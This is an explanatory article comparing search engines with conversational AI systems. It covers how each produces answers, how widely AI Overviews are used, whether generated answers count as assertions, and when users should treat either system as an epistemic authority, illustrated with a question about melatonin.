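# How conversational AI differs from search engines in authority, persuasion and user trust

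## What a search engine and a chat system each do with a question

A search engine finds web pages that match a query and ranks them. Google Search is the most popular in the world. A chat system is a language model that answers in its own words and takes follow-up questions. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini are among the largest. For most of the web's history, people with a question got a list of links and read the linked pages. Many now get a paragraph that answers the question. Philosophers, psychologists and lawyers disagree about whether such a paragraph deserves more trust than a list of links, whether people do trust it more, how much it influences their opinions and purchases, and who should be responsible for its mistakes. The answers depend a good deal on how each kind of system produces its reply.

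### From a query to a ranked list

Google's search engine works in three stages, the first of which is crawling. No central registry of web pages exists, so a program called Googlebot has to find them, mostly by following links from pages it has already visited and partly from lists that site owners submit. It then downloads their text, images and video. It does not fetch every page, because some owners forbid it, some pages require a login, and an algorithm sets how often it visits each site and how many pages it fetches.

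The next step is indexing. Google's software analyses each page's text, title and image descriptions. It groups pages with similar content and picks one to represent the group. It also records details such as the page's language and the country the page concerns. Google stores this information in its index, a database that works roughly like the index of a book, listing where each term occurs. The index doesn't include every page, but by Google's count it holds hundreds of billions.

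The last stage, serving, begins when someone types a query. The software searches the index for matching pages, including pages that do not contain the exact words of the query, and orders them by estimated quality and relevance. The order depends on hundreds of factors, which can include the user's location, language and device, so a search for bicycle repair shops gives different results in Paris and in Hong Kong. Google does not take payment for a higher rank, though it sells advertisements separately. The output is a ranked list of links with short extracts, and Google itself writes nothing about the subject of the query.

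### From a question to a written answer

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The system picks one token, usually one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and runs the computation again, and so on until the answer ends. If *q* is the question and *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product of these single steps:

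P(*w*₁, …, *w*ₙ | *q*) = P(*w*₁ | *q*) × P(*w*₂ | *q*, *w*₁) × … × P(*w*ₙ | *q*, *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ₋₁)

After "Melatonin appears to be safe for short-term", a well-trained model puts most of the probability on "use".

The probabilities come from training. Developers first adjust the network's billions of parameters until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. They then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers, which is why it answers a question instead of continuing with more questions like it. What it learned about melatonin from thousands of pages is spread across those parameters, with no record of which page contributed what. A model working alone therefore can't reliably provide provenance, which is information about who made a claim, where and on what evidence. It can write a reference, but it generates the reference the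 same way as the rest of its text.

Retrieval-augmented generation deals with part of this problem. The system runs a search and adds text from the pages it finds to the model's input, alongside the question, so that the probabilities depend on those pages as well as on training. Google generates answers in its search engine this way. Its ordinary ranking systems and index supply the pages, the model draws on them to write the answer, and links to supporting pages appear with the text. The model may first split the question into several queries, which Google calls query fan-out. If someone asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, the model might search separately for herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent them.

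A chat system of this kind therefore contains a search engine. The links show where some of the information came from, but the model still writes the sentences, and nothing guarantees that a sentence agrees with the page linked beside it, or that any page supports it. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) recounts a test that researchers at the University of Washington described in 2024. When asked about "Jevin's theory of social echoes", which the researchers had made up, the AI search products Perplexity and Arc confidently explained the theory and supplied bogus references. A plain search engine could have returned irrelevant pages, but it could not have written the explanation.

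### One question, five displays

Suppose someone asks, "Is melatonin safe to take every night?" Melatonin is a hormone that the body produces in the evening, and shops in some countries sell it as a sleep aid.

A search engine might return ten links, including a national health service, two or three hospitals, a sleep charity, a newspaper article about a recent study, a company that makes supplements, and a forum where people compare doses. The system has only selected and ranked these pages, though that already gives it a good deal of influence, since it has put them ahead of thousands of others and the health service ahead of the forum. But the pages differ in tone and perhaps in substance, each carries its owner's name, and the user still has to choose which to open and whom to believe.

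A search engine may also give a direct answer, which is a single answer that appears above the links or instead of them. For example, a box above the links might contain two sentences copied from one hospital's page, saying that short-term use of melatonin is safe for most adults and that doctors know less about use over many months. The box names the hospital. The system has added extraction by choosing one source over the other nine and one passage over the rest of the page, which may also list the people who should not take melatonin.

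In a generated summary, a language model writes the text in the box. Google calls its version AI Overviews. The text might combine four of the ten pages: melatonin suits most adults for short periods, the evidence on years of nightly use is thin, some people get headaches or feel drowsy the next day, and anyone on other medicines should check with a doctor. Perhaps none of the four pages contains all of that. This synthesis allows a new kind of error, because the summary can include a claim that appears in none of its sources. Aral and colleagues mention a Google AI result stating that women who had an abortion ran higher risks of infection and haemorrhage. The study behind it had found those risks in the women who chose not to have an abortion.

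A chat system is more likely to open with a verdict. It might reply, "Yes, for most healthy adults, at a low dose and for a few weeks, but it is better not to make it a permanent habit without finding out what is disturbing your sleep." The considerations are the same as in the summary, but the system has weighed them and reached a conclusion, so the user can stop reading after the first line. However, a generated summary can also begin with "Yes", and a cautious chat answer can list considerations without reaching a conclusion.

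The user then writes back that she is 68 and takes warfarin, a drug that thins the blood. The system revises its advice, saying that melatonin may add to the risk of bleeding and that she should speak to whoever manages her warfarin before she takes any. She adds that she has slept badly since her husband died in the spring, and the conversation turns to grief and to a talking therapy for insomnia that doctors often recommend before pills. By now the system is fitting its advice to her. She could have found all these facts with a search engine, but only if she had thought to search for melatonin and warfarin together, and no results page would have responded to her remark about her husband.

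### Features more than companies

A user can now get all five displays from one company in a single visit. Google's guide for site owners, *AI features and your website*, describes AI Overviews as a way to get the gist of a complicated topic, and AI Mode, a chat system inside Google Search, as suited to questions that need exploration or comparison. Since May 2026, according to Google's *A new era for AI Search*, a user can ask a follow-up question from an AI Overview and continue in AI Mode without losing the earlier context. In the same announcement, Google expanded an option to connect AI Mode to the user's Gmail and photographs, making it available in nearly 200 countries and territories. AI Mode can then partly fit its answers to the user before the user has explained anything. Chat companies have also moved toward search. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a web search that returns links, and Perplexity's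 main product is generated answers with sources.

"Search versus chat" is therefore mostly a comparison of features, and the brand names are only a rough guide to which features a person had. An experiment that gives half its participants Google and the other half ChatGPT simultaneously changes how many sources are in view, who wrote the text, how sure it sounds, and whether the user can reply. If the two groups end up with different beliefs, researchers cannot tell from the design alone which change was responsible.

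Users also seem to compare the two by their features. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2025), in *Personality over Precision*, surveyed people in the United States who had used both Google and ChatGPT, and analysed 173 of them, of whom 113 used both every day and 60 used only Google daily. When people in either group preferred ChatGPT, their main reason was its personalised responses. The design features they praised most often were its responsiveness and the flow of the interaction. They also liked the absence of advertisements, especially those who used only Google daily, but that is a business decision and could change even if the technology stayed the same.

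### How many people meet each display

Google decides whether a query gets a generated summary on its results page. To find out how often this happens, Aral and colleagues ran 24,000 queries across 243 countries in 2024 and 2025 and collected 2.8 million AI and traditional results. They took the queries from collections of real searches and questions. They ran the same set of about 12,000 in both years, so a change in the results has to come from Google rather than from different queries.

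AI Overviews spread from 7 countries to 229. In the United States, the share of queries that produced one rose from 42% to 67%, and in most countries with access in 2025 it was between 55% and 70%. Among the exceptions, Iceland got summaries for 7.4% of queries and Somalia for 8.3%, while France, Turkey, Iran, China and Cuba got none. In the countries that gained access in 2025, questions produced a summary 60% of the time, statements 37%, and searches for a particular website 12%. Worldwide in 2025, summaries appeared for 65% of general knowledge queries, 58% of health queries and 13% of shopping queries. Health queries phrased as questions, like the melatonin one, therefore tend to get a summary.

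These percentages do not measure the share of all Google searches that produce a summary, because two thirds of the sample were questions, the form most likely to trigger one, and everyday searching probably includes many more searches for a particular site. All the queries were in English, so the results for Japan or Brazil describe what an English speaker there would have seen. The starting figure is seven countries because the first round of queries covered only the seven where Google publicly offered the feature in 2024.

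The share of queries with a summary rose most sharply for Covid, from 1% to 66%. Aral and colleagues connect this with President Trump's January 2025 order against government pressure on platforms over misinformation. The connection is possible, but the two rounds of queries in those seven countries were almost ten months apart and included only 74 Covid queries, which is too little evidence to show when or why the change happened. They also found that Covid summaries carried references only half the time, compared with 92% for all other subjects.

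They also compared the content of the two displays. They converted each sentence or bullet point of a summary, and each extract on a results page, into a vector that represents its meaning, then measured variety as the average distance (one minus the cosine) between all pairs. Summaries were less varied than results pages on every topic. Any single text would probably be less varied than extracts from many authors, but people who read the summaries still see less variety. Summaries also linked more often to the thousand most visited sites and less often to sources with high credibility ratings, though the credibility result is limited because the ratings covered only about a fifth of the sites.

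Use has kept growing since. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), reported in *I/O 2026* that AI Overviews had over 2.5 billion monthly users in May and AI Mode had over 1 billion. Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that the separate Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users by October. OpenAI counted more than 1.2 billion weekly users of ChatGPT by December, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. These totals are not quite comparable, because people choose to open ChatGPT, whereas a "user" of AI Overviews may only have searched as usual.

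Chat systems have not so far replaced search engines. Google said its queries were growing faster in the third quarter of 2026 than at any time in five years, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). In 2025 Yazan and colleagues cited estimates of 14 to 16 billion Google searches a day and roughly 1 billion ChatGPT prompts, many of which were requests for code or help with writing. The larger change may be within search itself, where people who never sought out a chat system now read text that a language model wrote.

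A chat system differs from a ranked list of links in three ways that matter most here. It interprets the question and what the sources collectively show. It also seems to endorse claims by presenting them as true, whereas a list of links only shows that other people have made them. And it sustains a dialogue, so the user can object or add a detail, such as that they take warfarin, and get a reply. A search engine may do some of this too, since ranking pages already involves guessing what the user meant, and people dispute whether the difference is one of kind or of degree.

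Trust is a user's belief that a source is accurate and dependable. A source is an epistemic authority on a subject if a person has good reason to take its word in place of their own judgement. Persuasion means changing someone's belief, attitude or choice through communication intended to do so. People can trust a source that has no authority, and they can be persuaded by an argument from a source they do not much trust.

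## Does a generated answer assert something that a list of links does not?

To assert something is to claim that it is so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes assertion as a speech act, which means something that people do by speaking, as they also ask, promise and warn. A doctor who tells a patient "Melatonin is safe for a few weeks" has asserted it. A librarian who hands the patient three books on sleep has not, even if that sentence appears in all three. A search engine seems to resemble the librarian and a chat system the doctor, and the comparison suggests an argument that the two differ in kind:

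1. By ranking pages, a search engine claims at most that they are relevant to the query.
2. A generated answer presents propositions as true.
3. Whoever presents a proposition as true vouches for it.
4. Therefore a chat system, or the company that makes it, vouches for its answers in a way that a search engine does not vouch for the pages it lists.

Vouching matters because people may ask whoever vouched for a claim to defend it or take it back, and may criticise them if it turns out to be false. Vouching does not make a claim more likely to be true, since liars vouch for what they say and a librarian may hand over excellent books without vouching for them.

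### Three accounts of assertion

Philosophers disagree about what makes a string of words an assertion, so whether chat systems assert anything depends a good deal on which account one uses.

One tradition explains assertion in terms of the speaker's intentions. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, describe Paul Grice's 1957 version, in which the speaker intends the hearer to believe something, to recognise this intention, and to believe it partly because of that recognition. A man who leaves a wet umbrella in the hall so that his wife will think it is raining meets only the first condition. If he tells her it is raining, he meets all three. On this account, the results page for a search about melatonin asserts nothing about it, although the people who wrote the linked pages do make assertions. A chat answer asserts something only if the model has such intentions, or if someone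 at the company has them about that particular sentence, which nobody there has read.

Another account holds that a speaker makes assertions only if a certain rule applies to them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*, one of the most prominent proposals is that people should assert only what they know. Cappelen and Dever list several rivals in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), including rules that require only that the claim be true or that the speaker have good grounds for it. A liar breaks such a rule but still asserts, just as a footballer who handles the ball is still playing football. The rule does not apply to ranking, since Google can list a page on which someone claims that melatonin is safe without knowing that it is. The confident explanations of the made-up "Jevin's theory of social echoes" were bad assertions if the rule applies to chat systems,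 and were not assertions at all if it doesn't.

On the commitment account, asserting a proposition means taking responsibility for it. Marsili divides this responsibility into two parts in *The definition of assertion* (2024). The speaker becomes accountable, so others may criticise them if the proposition is false. They must also answer challenges such as "Is that true?" by giving reasons or by deferring to someone whose word they relied on. If they can do neither, they must retract the claim. Marsili adds that the speaker must explicitly present the proposition as true, since a person can take on this kind of commitment without asserting anything.

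The two systems differ most on this account. Someone who finds a false claim through a search engine can criticise the page's author, but can only ask Google why it ranked the page so high. Someone who gets the claim from a chat system can type "Is that true?", and the system will usually offer reasons, point to a page or withdraw the claim. It therefore behaves as if it had the duty to respond, though it is harder to say whether anyone is accountable for the claim.

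### What a search engine claims by ranking

Narayanan and De Cremer (2022), in *"Google Told Me So!"*, doubt that ranking has as little influence on beliefs as the argument suggests. They imagine Betty, who asks her well-read friend Ashish whether climate change is real. He hands her a pile of articles, with the most relevant and useful on top, and adds no comment. Betty trusts him, reads the top few and forms her beliefs from them. Ashish has influenced what she believes without asserting anything about the climate. Google's algorithms influence people who search for the answer in much the same way.

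Narayanan and De Cremer call this influence "bent testimony", a term from the philosopher Regina Rini's work on people sharing news stories on social media. Nobody has settled whether sharing a story means endorsing it, but readers tend to assume it does. Narayanan and De Cremer see the same ambiguity in search. Users easily take "This article claiming P will be useful to you" to mean "P", and Google encourages this by describing its rankings sometimes in terms of relevance and sometimes in terms of expertise and trustworthiness. Users mostly open the top few links, which often agree, and come away with a single claim that they attribute to Google ("Google told me").

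However, Narayanan and De Cremer argue only that people treat search engines as if they testify, not that search engines really do. The clicking behaviour they cite also has other explanations. Some of the research they mention found that a long list overwhelms people, who then use the order as a shortcut. A user who opens the top link to save time does not necessarily think Google has endorsed every sentence on the page.

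Suppose a hospital's page warns against taking melatonin for years, and a supplement company's page recommends taking it for life. Google can rank these pages first and second without contradicting itself, but a doctor who told a patient both things would contradict herself. So Google does not assert either piece of advice by listing the pages.

However, a ranking conveys more than relevance. Quality also affects the order, so a high position suggests that a page is worth consulting. If a fraudulent clinic comes first, the user can fairly complain about Google as well as the clinic. The first premise still holds if we widen it to say that a search engine, by ranking pages, claims they are relevant and worth reading. The search engine still makes no claim about melatonin.

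### Whether a language model can present something as true

People already treat some of a chat system's output as statements of fact, but not all of it. Williams and Bayne point out that a false sentence counts as a "hallucination" when it answers a factual question, but not when it appears in a short story the user requested. Calling it a hallucination makes sense only if the system presented the sentence as fact. Williams and Bayne also note that chat systems often defend, explain and retract their statements, as people are expected to do when they assert something.

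Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) argue in *ChatGPT is bullshit* that ChatGPT's output is bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speech produced without concern for whether it is true. If ChatGPT has no intentions, they argue, it does not intend to convey truths, and if it does have intentions, they come from a design whose aim is to produce text that resembles human writing. Either way it is indifferent to truth, so its output is at least "soft" bullshit. They suggest more tentatively that the output may also be "hard" bullshit, which misleads the audience about what the speaker is trying to do, because ChatGPT gives the impression of caring whether its answer is right.

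But a speaker who doesn't care whether a claim is true can still present it as true. A student who bluffs through an exam presents the answers as facts, and the examiner marks them wrong. Bluffing works only because it looks like ordinary assertion. If Hicks and colleagues are right, users have a reason to distrust generated answers, but those answers still present claims as true.

Their account of what the systems are for is also open to question, because it fits less well when developers have trained a model for accuracy as well as text prediction. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that this further training may give a model's outputs a "descriptive function", meaning that their job is to be true or informative. A thermometer has no mind, but its readings have the job of matching the temperature, so a reading that doesn't match is an error, and an answer about melatonin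 can be an error in the same way.

Another objection is that assertion depends on belief. The philosopher Bernard Williams wrote in 1973 that our concept of assertion is tied to deciding to say something that does or doesn't mirror what one believes. On this view, a system that cannot believe anything can neither assert nor lie. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (Almotahari, 2025) quotes a reply by Freiman and Miller about airport announcements. When an employee announces over a loudspeaker that a flight will leave from gate 12, passengers take this as an assertion. If a computer makes the same announcement, it serves the same purpose and passengers learn the gate in the same way. A defender of machine assertion can call this "quasi-assertion" and ask what belief would add.

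It is also uncertain whether chat systems lack belief in what they say. Williams and Bayne describe an experiment in which Marks and Tegmark found patterns in the internal activity of two of Meta's LLaMA models that tracked whether a statement was true. When Marks and Tegmark shifted the activity along those patterns, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. Beliefs play this role, but a state can play it without being a belief in the full sense. Williams and Bayne conclude that chat systems are "proto-asserters", somewhat like a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today, and who has some of the abilities that assertion requires and others only in part. They also quote Green and Michel, who doubt that anything can perform a speech act to a degree.

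The airport example is enough to support the second premise. An announcement can present a gate number as true whether or not the machine that plays it believes anything, and so can an answer about melatonin. The premise holds as a claim about the answer and how people use it, but it does not show that the model has asserted anything, and the next step of the argument needs more than the text itself. *The Polite Liar* (2025) gives the example of a model that has no access to anyone's calendar and writes "The meeting is at 3 PM". The sentence is presented as something the user can rely on, as a colleague's would be, but the model has no grounds for it.

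### Who vouches for the answer

A talking clock presents the time as true, but nobody thinks the clock vouches for it. If a chat system does vouch for its answers, that must be because the rules of assertion apply to the system as they do to people.

Perhaps a speaker has to understand those rules. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) tested 12 language models with sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", which could be true but would be absurd to assert. The models largely recognised that such sentences are odd. As speakers they followed a norm of assertion, but as listeners they did not use it, and their written reasoning suggested that they were recalling a rule. Models can evidently conform to the norm without working out what it requires of the speaker.

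Butlin and Viebahn set a different condition for assertion, that other people must be able to sanction the speaker. Williams and Bayne explain that this requires listeners to keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker to be sensitive to this, and a loss of credibility to be bad for the speaker. Chat systems meet the first requirement, since users notice which ones get things wrong. Some may meet the second, because developers use human ratings to adjust them. But Butlin and Viebahn argue that none meets the third. They imagine a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after users press a button enough times to report wrong readings. It responds to criticism but isn't harmed by it, because nothing matters to it. Losing credibility would probably be bad for a chat system only if the system were conscious or cared about something, and they see little reason to think that either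 is true of current systems. They therefore conclude that a model cannot assert anything, though they allow that its outputs may aim at truth.

This explains why a chat system's retraction seems hollow. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz point out that chat systems routinely produce text in the form of an apology, but doubt that these systems are the kind of agent that can apologise. Similarly, when a chat system writes "You're right, I was wrong about the warfarin", it corrects the information, but no one has lost face or has a reputation to repair.

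Almotahari reaches the same conclusion through an argument about cooperation. Ideally, a speaker considers what the hearer wants from the conversation and tries to get things right for them, which Almotahari calls "discursive respect". We owe the speaker the same respect in return, because otherwise we would be taking advantage of their efforts. But we owe no such respect to a language model. On this view, it follows that the model has none for us, so it cannot cooperate and cannot pass on knowledge in the way that assertion does.

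A critic could reply that the hearer needs only a system that reliably fits its answers to her purposes, regardless of what she owes it. When the chat system changed its advice because the user took warfarin, she got what a considerate speaker would have given her. Almotahari can accept that she learned something, since on this view a model might inform people as a reliable clock does. Almotahari also says that the narrow use of "assertion" is partly a choice of terminology. The argument is therefore better support for the view that the model is not a conversational partner than for the view that its answers make no claims.

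If the model can't vouch for an answer, perhaps the company vouches for it through the model. In a 2013 proposal that Williams and Bayne discuss, Nickel compares a machine to an eight-year-old whose father sends her to buy flour. When she asks for the flour, she is making her father's request. Green and Michel describe a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and takes responsibility for whatever the system writes. Williams and Bayne accept that this case is clearer, but think it tells us little about a general-purpose chat system. The police have adopted the fines as their own, whereas nobody at OpenAI decided to tell this user that melatonin is safe.

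Butlin and Viebahn add a dilemma. If the system is like someone reading from a script, it contributes nothing of its own, but then someone else would have to have written the script. If it is like a spokesperson who interprets an employer's views, it needs the abilities that are in doubt, because a spokesperson makes her own assertions about what the employer thinks.

Still, a company can be responsible for a claim without having asserted it. A restaurant owner answers for a dish she never tasted, because she hired the cook and sold the meal. Similarly, a company that trains a model to give informative answers, and offers it to the public for that purpose, has invited people to rely on those answers. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that accountability cannot pass to machines, and if so, it has to stay with people and organisations. How much the company vouches for depends partly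 on what it has led users to expect. A warning that answers may contain mistakes somewhat reduces what the company vouches for, though a warning that appears under every answer doesn't help users tell which ones to doubt.

The third premise is therefore false as stated. It holds for people, but current models can present something as true without being able to vouch for it. A weaker version of the conclusion still holds. A generated answer, unlike a ranking, presents claims about the subject as true, and the company is the best candidate to be held responsible for them, even if it has not asserted them itself.

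### Cases between a list and a verdict

An autocomplete suggestion does not assert anything. If a user types "melatonin is" and Google suggests "melatonin is addictive", it would be odd to ask Google whether that is true, because it has only offered a way to finish the query. IAPP's *Hillary Clinton, Google and algorithmic transparency* explains that Google's suggestions depend on popular searches, the user's location and their previous searches. At most, then, the suggestion implies that other people have searched for the phrase. It may still put an idea into someone's head, particularly when the phrase is a person's name followed by "fraud", so there can be good reasons to object to it.

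Extracted snippets are harder to classify. When Google copies two sentences from a hospital's page into a box above the links, the hospital is the one that asserted them. But if a customer asked a pharmacist whether melatonin is safe, and the pharmacist only read two sentences aloud from a leaflet, the customer would reasonably assume that the pharmacist agreed with them. Placing the box above competing pages as the answer to a question similarly suggests that Google agrees with the hospital. Narayanan and De Cremer think that features like this come about as close as Google gets to asserting something directly. On Marsili's account, Google can still legitimately respond to a challenge by deferring to the hospital. A search engine could therefore come close to endorsing an answer before any language model was involved, so the distinction between linking to sources and asserting an answer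 applies within the results page as well as between search engines and chat systems.

When a summary paraphrases a single page, its wording determines what it asserts. "According to the hospital, short-term use is safe for most adults" is a claim about what the hospital says. Without "according to the hospital", it becomes a claim about melatonin, even with a link beside it. If the summary misstates the page, as in the Google result that reversed a study's findings about abortion, Google cannot attribute the false statement to the source, because only Google made it.

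A hedged answer with citations asserts less than an unhedged one, but it usually asserts something. Marsili contrasts assertions with guesses. If a friend says "I guess it's safe", you can ask what makes her think so, but it would be a little strange to demand proof. "Studies suggest that melatonin is safe for short-term use, but few have followed people for years" is hedged differently. It makes a definite claim about the state of the research, which is false if many studies have followed people for years. The links let the reader check the claim, and they let the company shift responsibility to the sources if the linked pages support it. A results page might list the same studies without claiming anything about what they show overall.

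The chat answer that begins "Yes" is the clearest case. The word takes its meaning from the question, so here it affirms that melatonin is safe to take every night, subject to the conditions that follow. None of the linked pages could have supplied that "Yes", because their authors were not replying to this user. She can also ask the chatbot "Are you sure?" and get an answer. This makes it hard for the company to claim that it only showed her what others had written, though it doesn't give the model beliefs or a reputation to lose. A Munich court took a similar view of AI Overviews in May 2026. According to Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, the court reasoned that an overview affirms the query and can contain assertions found in none of the pages it cites.

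## When does either system deserve to be treated as an authority?

A chat system can present a claim as true without giving anyone a good reason to believe it. Philosophers who study epistemic authority ask when a person should take a source's word, and much of the recent debate starts from a 2012 book by Linda Zagzebski. As Jäger explains in *Epistemic Authority* (2022), Zagzebski defines an authority as someone who does what I would do if I were more conscientious, or better at getting to the truth. On this definition, a patient should treat her doctor as an authority on sleeping pills if she judges, after honest thought, that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing the doctor than by working it out alone.

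Authority in this sense is always limited to a particular subject, person and time. A virologist has it on viruses but usually not on plumbing. An authority must also be substantially more reliable than the person relying on it, so someone who is right 80% of the time is not an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. Authority can also be lost. If a doctor who has always given sensible advice one day tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day, the patient should stop listening to her.

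### Replacing one's own reasons

Zagzebski's most disputed claim is that the doctor's opinion should replace the patient's own reasons rather than be weighed against them, which philosophers call preemption. Suppose the patient believes that melatonin is harmless because the body makes it, and the doctor warns her against taking it for years. According to Zagzebski, the patient need not forget her reason, but she should no longer give it any weight.

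The main argument for deferring to an authority, which Zagzebski takes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, is based on track records. Suppose a doctor gets 90% of yes-or-no questions about sleeping pills right, a patient gets 70% right, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 34% of questions (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7), and when they disagree the doctor will be right 79% of the time (0.27 ÷ 0.34). If the patient overrules the doctor without some special reason, she will therefore probably be wrong. If she always follows the doctor, she will be right as often as the doctor is.

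But the same numbers are a reason for her not to discard her own view. When she and the doctor agree, they are right 95% of the time (0.63 ÷ 0.66). If she ignored her own opinion, she would be 90% confident in the doctor's whether or not they agreed, when she should be more confident if they agree and less if they don't. Jäger reports a similar argument by Dormandy, that an authority's belief and an independent reason together support a claim better than the authority's belief alone.

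The main objection to preemption is that a layperson should give an expert's testimony heavy weight but still count her own reasons, because even a very good authority does not know everything. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot calculated a route and an altitude for a long flight. His instructor called the plan nonsense, gave him a different route, refused to explain and took off. Bocheński followed him, but could not tell whether the instructor had considered his reasons. A patient who takes warfarin and knows that her doctor hasn't seen her list of medicines is in a stronger position than Bocheński, because she knows something relevant that the doctor doesn't.

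Preemption also fits badly with what many authorities try to do. A good teacher wants pupils to see where their reasoning went wrong, which pupils can't do if they discard it and memorise the answer. Jäger accepts that complete deference may be right when someone has no idea about a question and the authority is known to be very reliable, but he doesn't think it is part of what it means to treat someone as an authority.

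### Whether a machine can qualify

Rico Hauswald argued in 2025 that language models can be "artificial epistemic authorities". An authority is supposed to know or understand more than the people who consult it, but on most accounts a language model has no beliefs and so knows nothing. Yet people consult chat systems much as novices consult experts. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, describes three responses that Hauswald considers: denying that models are authorities, granting that they have beliefs, or changing the definition of authority. Hauswald chooses the third. On his account, a user defers to a system by treating its outputs as signs of what is true that are strong enough to settle what the user believes. This requires the outputs to be reliably connected to the truth, but it doesn't require the system to have beliefs.

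Hauswald's definition may be too broad. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, points out that tree rings reliably show a tree's age, so on this definition they would be an authority on it, and "authority" would mean no more than "reliable". One way to exclude the tree is to use Jäger's fuller definition, which requires an authority to be able and prepared to help people with their questions. A chat system may not be "prepared" to help in the way a doctor is, but like a doctor and unlike a tree, it can take a question in the user's own words, fit the answer to her situation and explain it again if she is confused.

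One of Mizrahi's two arguments against granting models authority builds on the claim that chat systems produce bullshit in Frankfurt's sense (speech indifferent to truth), which Mizrahi thinks deserves no epistemic respect. Hauswald has since asked, in the title of a reply for the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, why there shouldn't be reliable "bullshit machines". A bookmaker may care only about profit, but the odds are still a good guide to which horse is likely to win. Indifference to truth is a reason to check a source's record, but it matters much less if the record turns out to be good.

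Mizrahi also argues that an authority must be able to take responsibility for what it tells people. Sparrow and colleagues (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, similarly hold that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only where people accept responsibility for them. This seems too strict a condition for belief, since a traveller can reasonably believe a station clock without knowing who is responsible for it. But responsibility does give people an indirect reason to trust a source. Doctors who could lose their licence have a motive to be careful, and patients who know nothing about medicine can rely on that. Users of a chat system have less reason to trust it unless somebody tests it and somebody is held responsible for its mistakes.

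Some philosophers take positions in between. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, deny that AI systems can be experts and allow them only a weak authority in certain contexts. They rely on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge through the knower's intellectual abilities and character. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply to a different critic that the comparison with experts was meant to show only that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They suggest that AI may be a new case of something that is both a scientific instrument and an expert.

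For users, the practical issue is how far to defer. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, accepts that some systems are authorities but argues that preemption is even riskier with them than with people. A system with an excellent average record can look infallible, so users may assume that it has already considered whatever they know. Lange would have the user hold back in four situations:

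- the question falls outside the area in which people have validated the system;
- there is evidence of bias or repeated errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
- the user has a reason that the system probably did not consider.

Otherwise, the user should defer. So the woman who takes warfarin should not act on an answer about melatonin that she got before she mentioned the warfarin.

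These conditions work best for specialised tools. A hospital can validate a program that reads chest scans and tell its doctors what the program is for. A chat system will answer questions about anything, and a user usually can't find out whether anyone has tested it on a particular topic, such as melatonin. She also can't hold back from trusting an answer because authorities disagree unless she knows that they do, and whether she learns this depends a good deal on how the system displays its answers.

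### Authority from rank

In a search engine, apparent authority comes from position. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, originally based their ranking on links. In their method, PageRank, every page shares out its score equally among the pages it links to, so a page does well if many others link to it, and better if those others have high scores themselves. In a web of *N* pages, the score of page *p* is

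PR(*p*) = (1 − *d*)/*N* + *d* × Σ PR(*q*)/*L*(*q*)

where the sum covers every page *q* that links to *p*, *L*(*q*) is the number of links on page *q*, and *d* is a constant, usually about 0.85. The result equals the chance of finding someone on page *p* if they wander the web by clicking links at random and occasionally jump to a random page. A hospital's page on melatonin that a health service and twenty charities link to will score far above a supplement company's page that nobody links to.

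Links are now only one of many factors in Google's ranking, but they show what sort of authority a rank can have. A link-based score summarises the choices of thousands of people who run websites. It can make Google a good guide to which pages are worth reading, but it doesn't make Google an authority on a topic such as melatonin. The score also favours popular pages, and popularity is a good sign of quality only if people tend to link to good pages.

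Users may defer to the ranking more than this justifies. Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues (2007), in *In Google we trust*, tracked the eye movements of college students as each did ten search tasks on Google. One group saw the results in Google's order. The researchers secretly swapped the top two results for a second group and reversed all ten for a third. The students strongly favoured links in high positions even when the extracts there were less relevant. When the order was worse, they studied the page more closely but still did less well at the tasks.

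The students came close to letting Google's ranking preempt their own judgement, though some may just have been saving effort. The effect may also vary between groups of users. Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski repeated the experiment in 2016 with 25 students in Germany (*We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*). Position still influenced where the students looked, but the relevance of an extract decided whether they clicked on it. Those who saw the reversed list spent an average of 37.6 seconds on the page, against 16.5 seconds for those who saw the normal one, which suggests that they noticed something was wrong and kept looking. With so few students and a different set of tasks, the experiment cannot show that people in general have become less deferential.

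Schultheiß and colleagues mention research by Schaer and others in which people judged the top search results only slightly more relevant than results further down. A search engine may therefore be very good at picking a few dozen pages out of billions, but the page it ranks first may deserve little more deference than the one it ranks eighth.

### Authority from a single voice

A chat system instead seems authoritative because the reader sees one fluent text. On a results page, a reader can see that a hospital and a supplement company disagree about long-term melatonin use. A chat system that draws on both pages might describe the conflict, resolve it or leave it out. If the answer mentions no conflict, the reader can't tell whether the sources disagreed.

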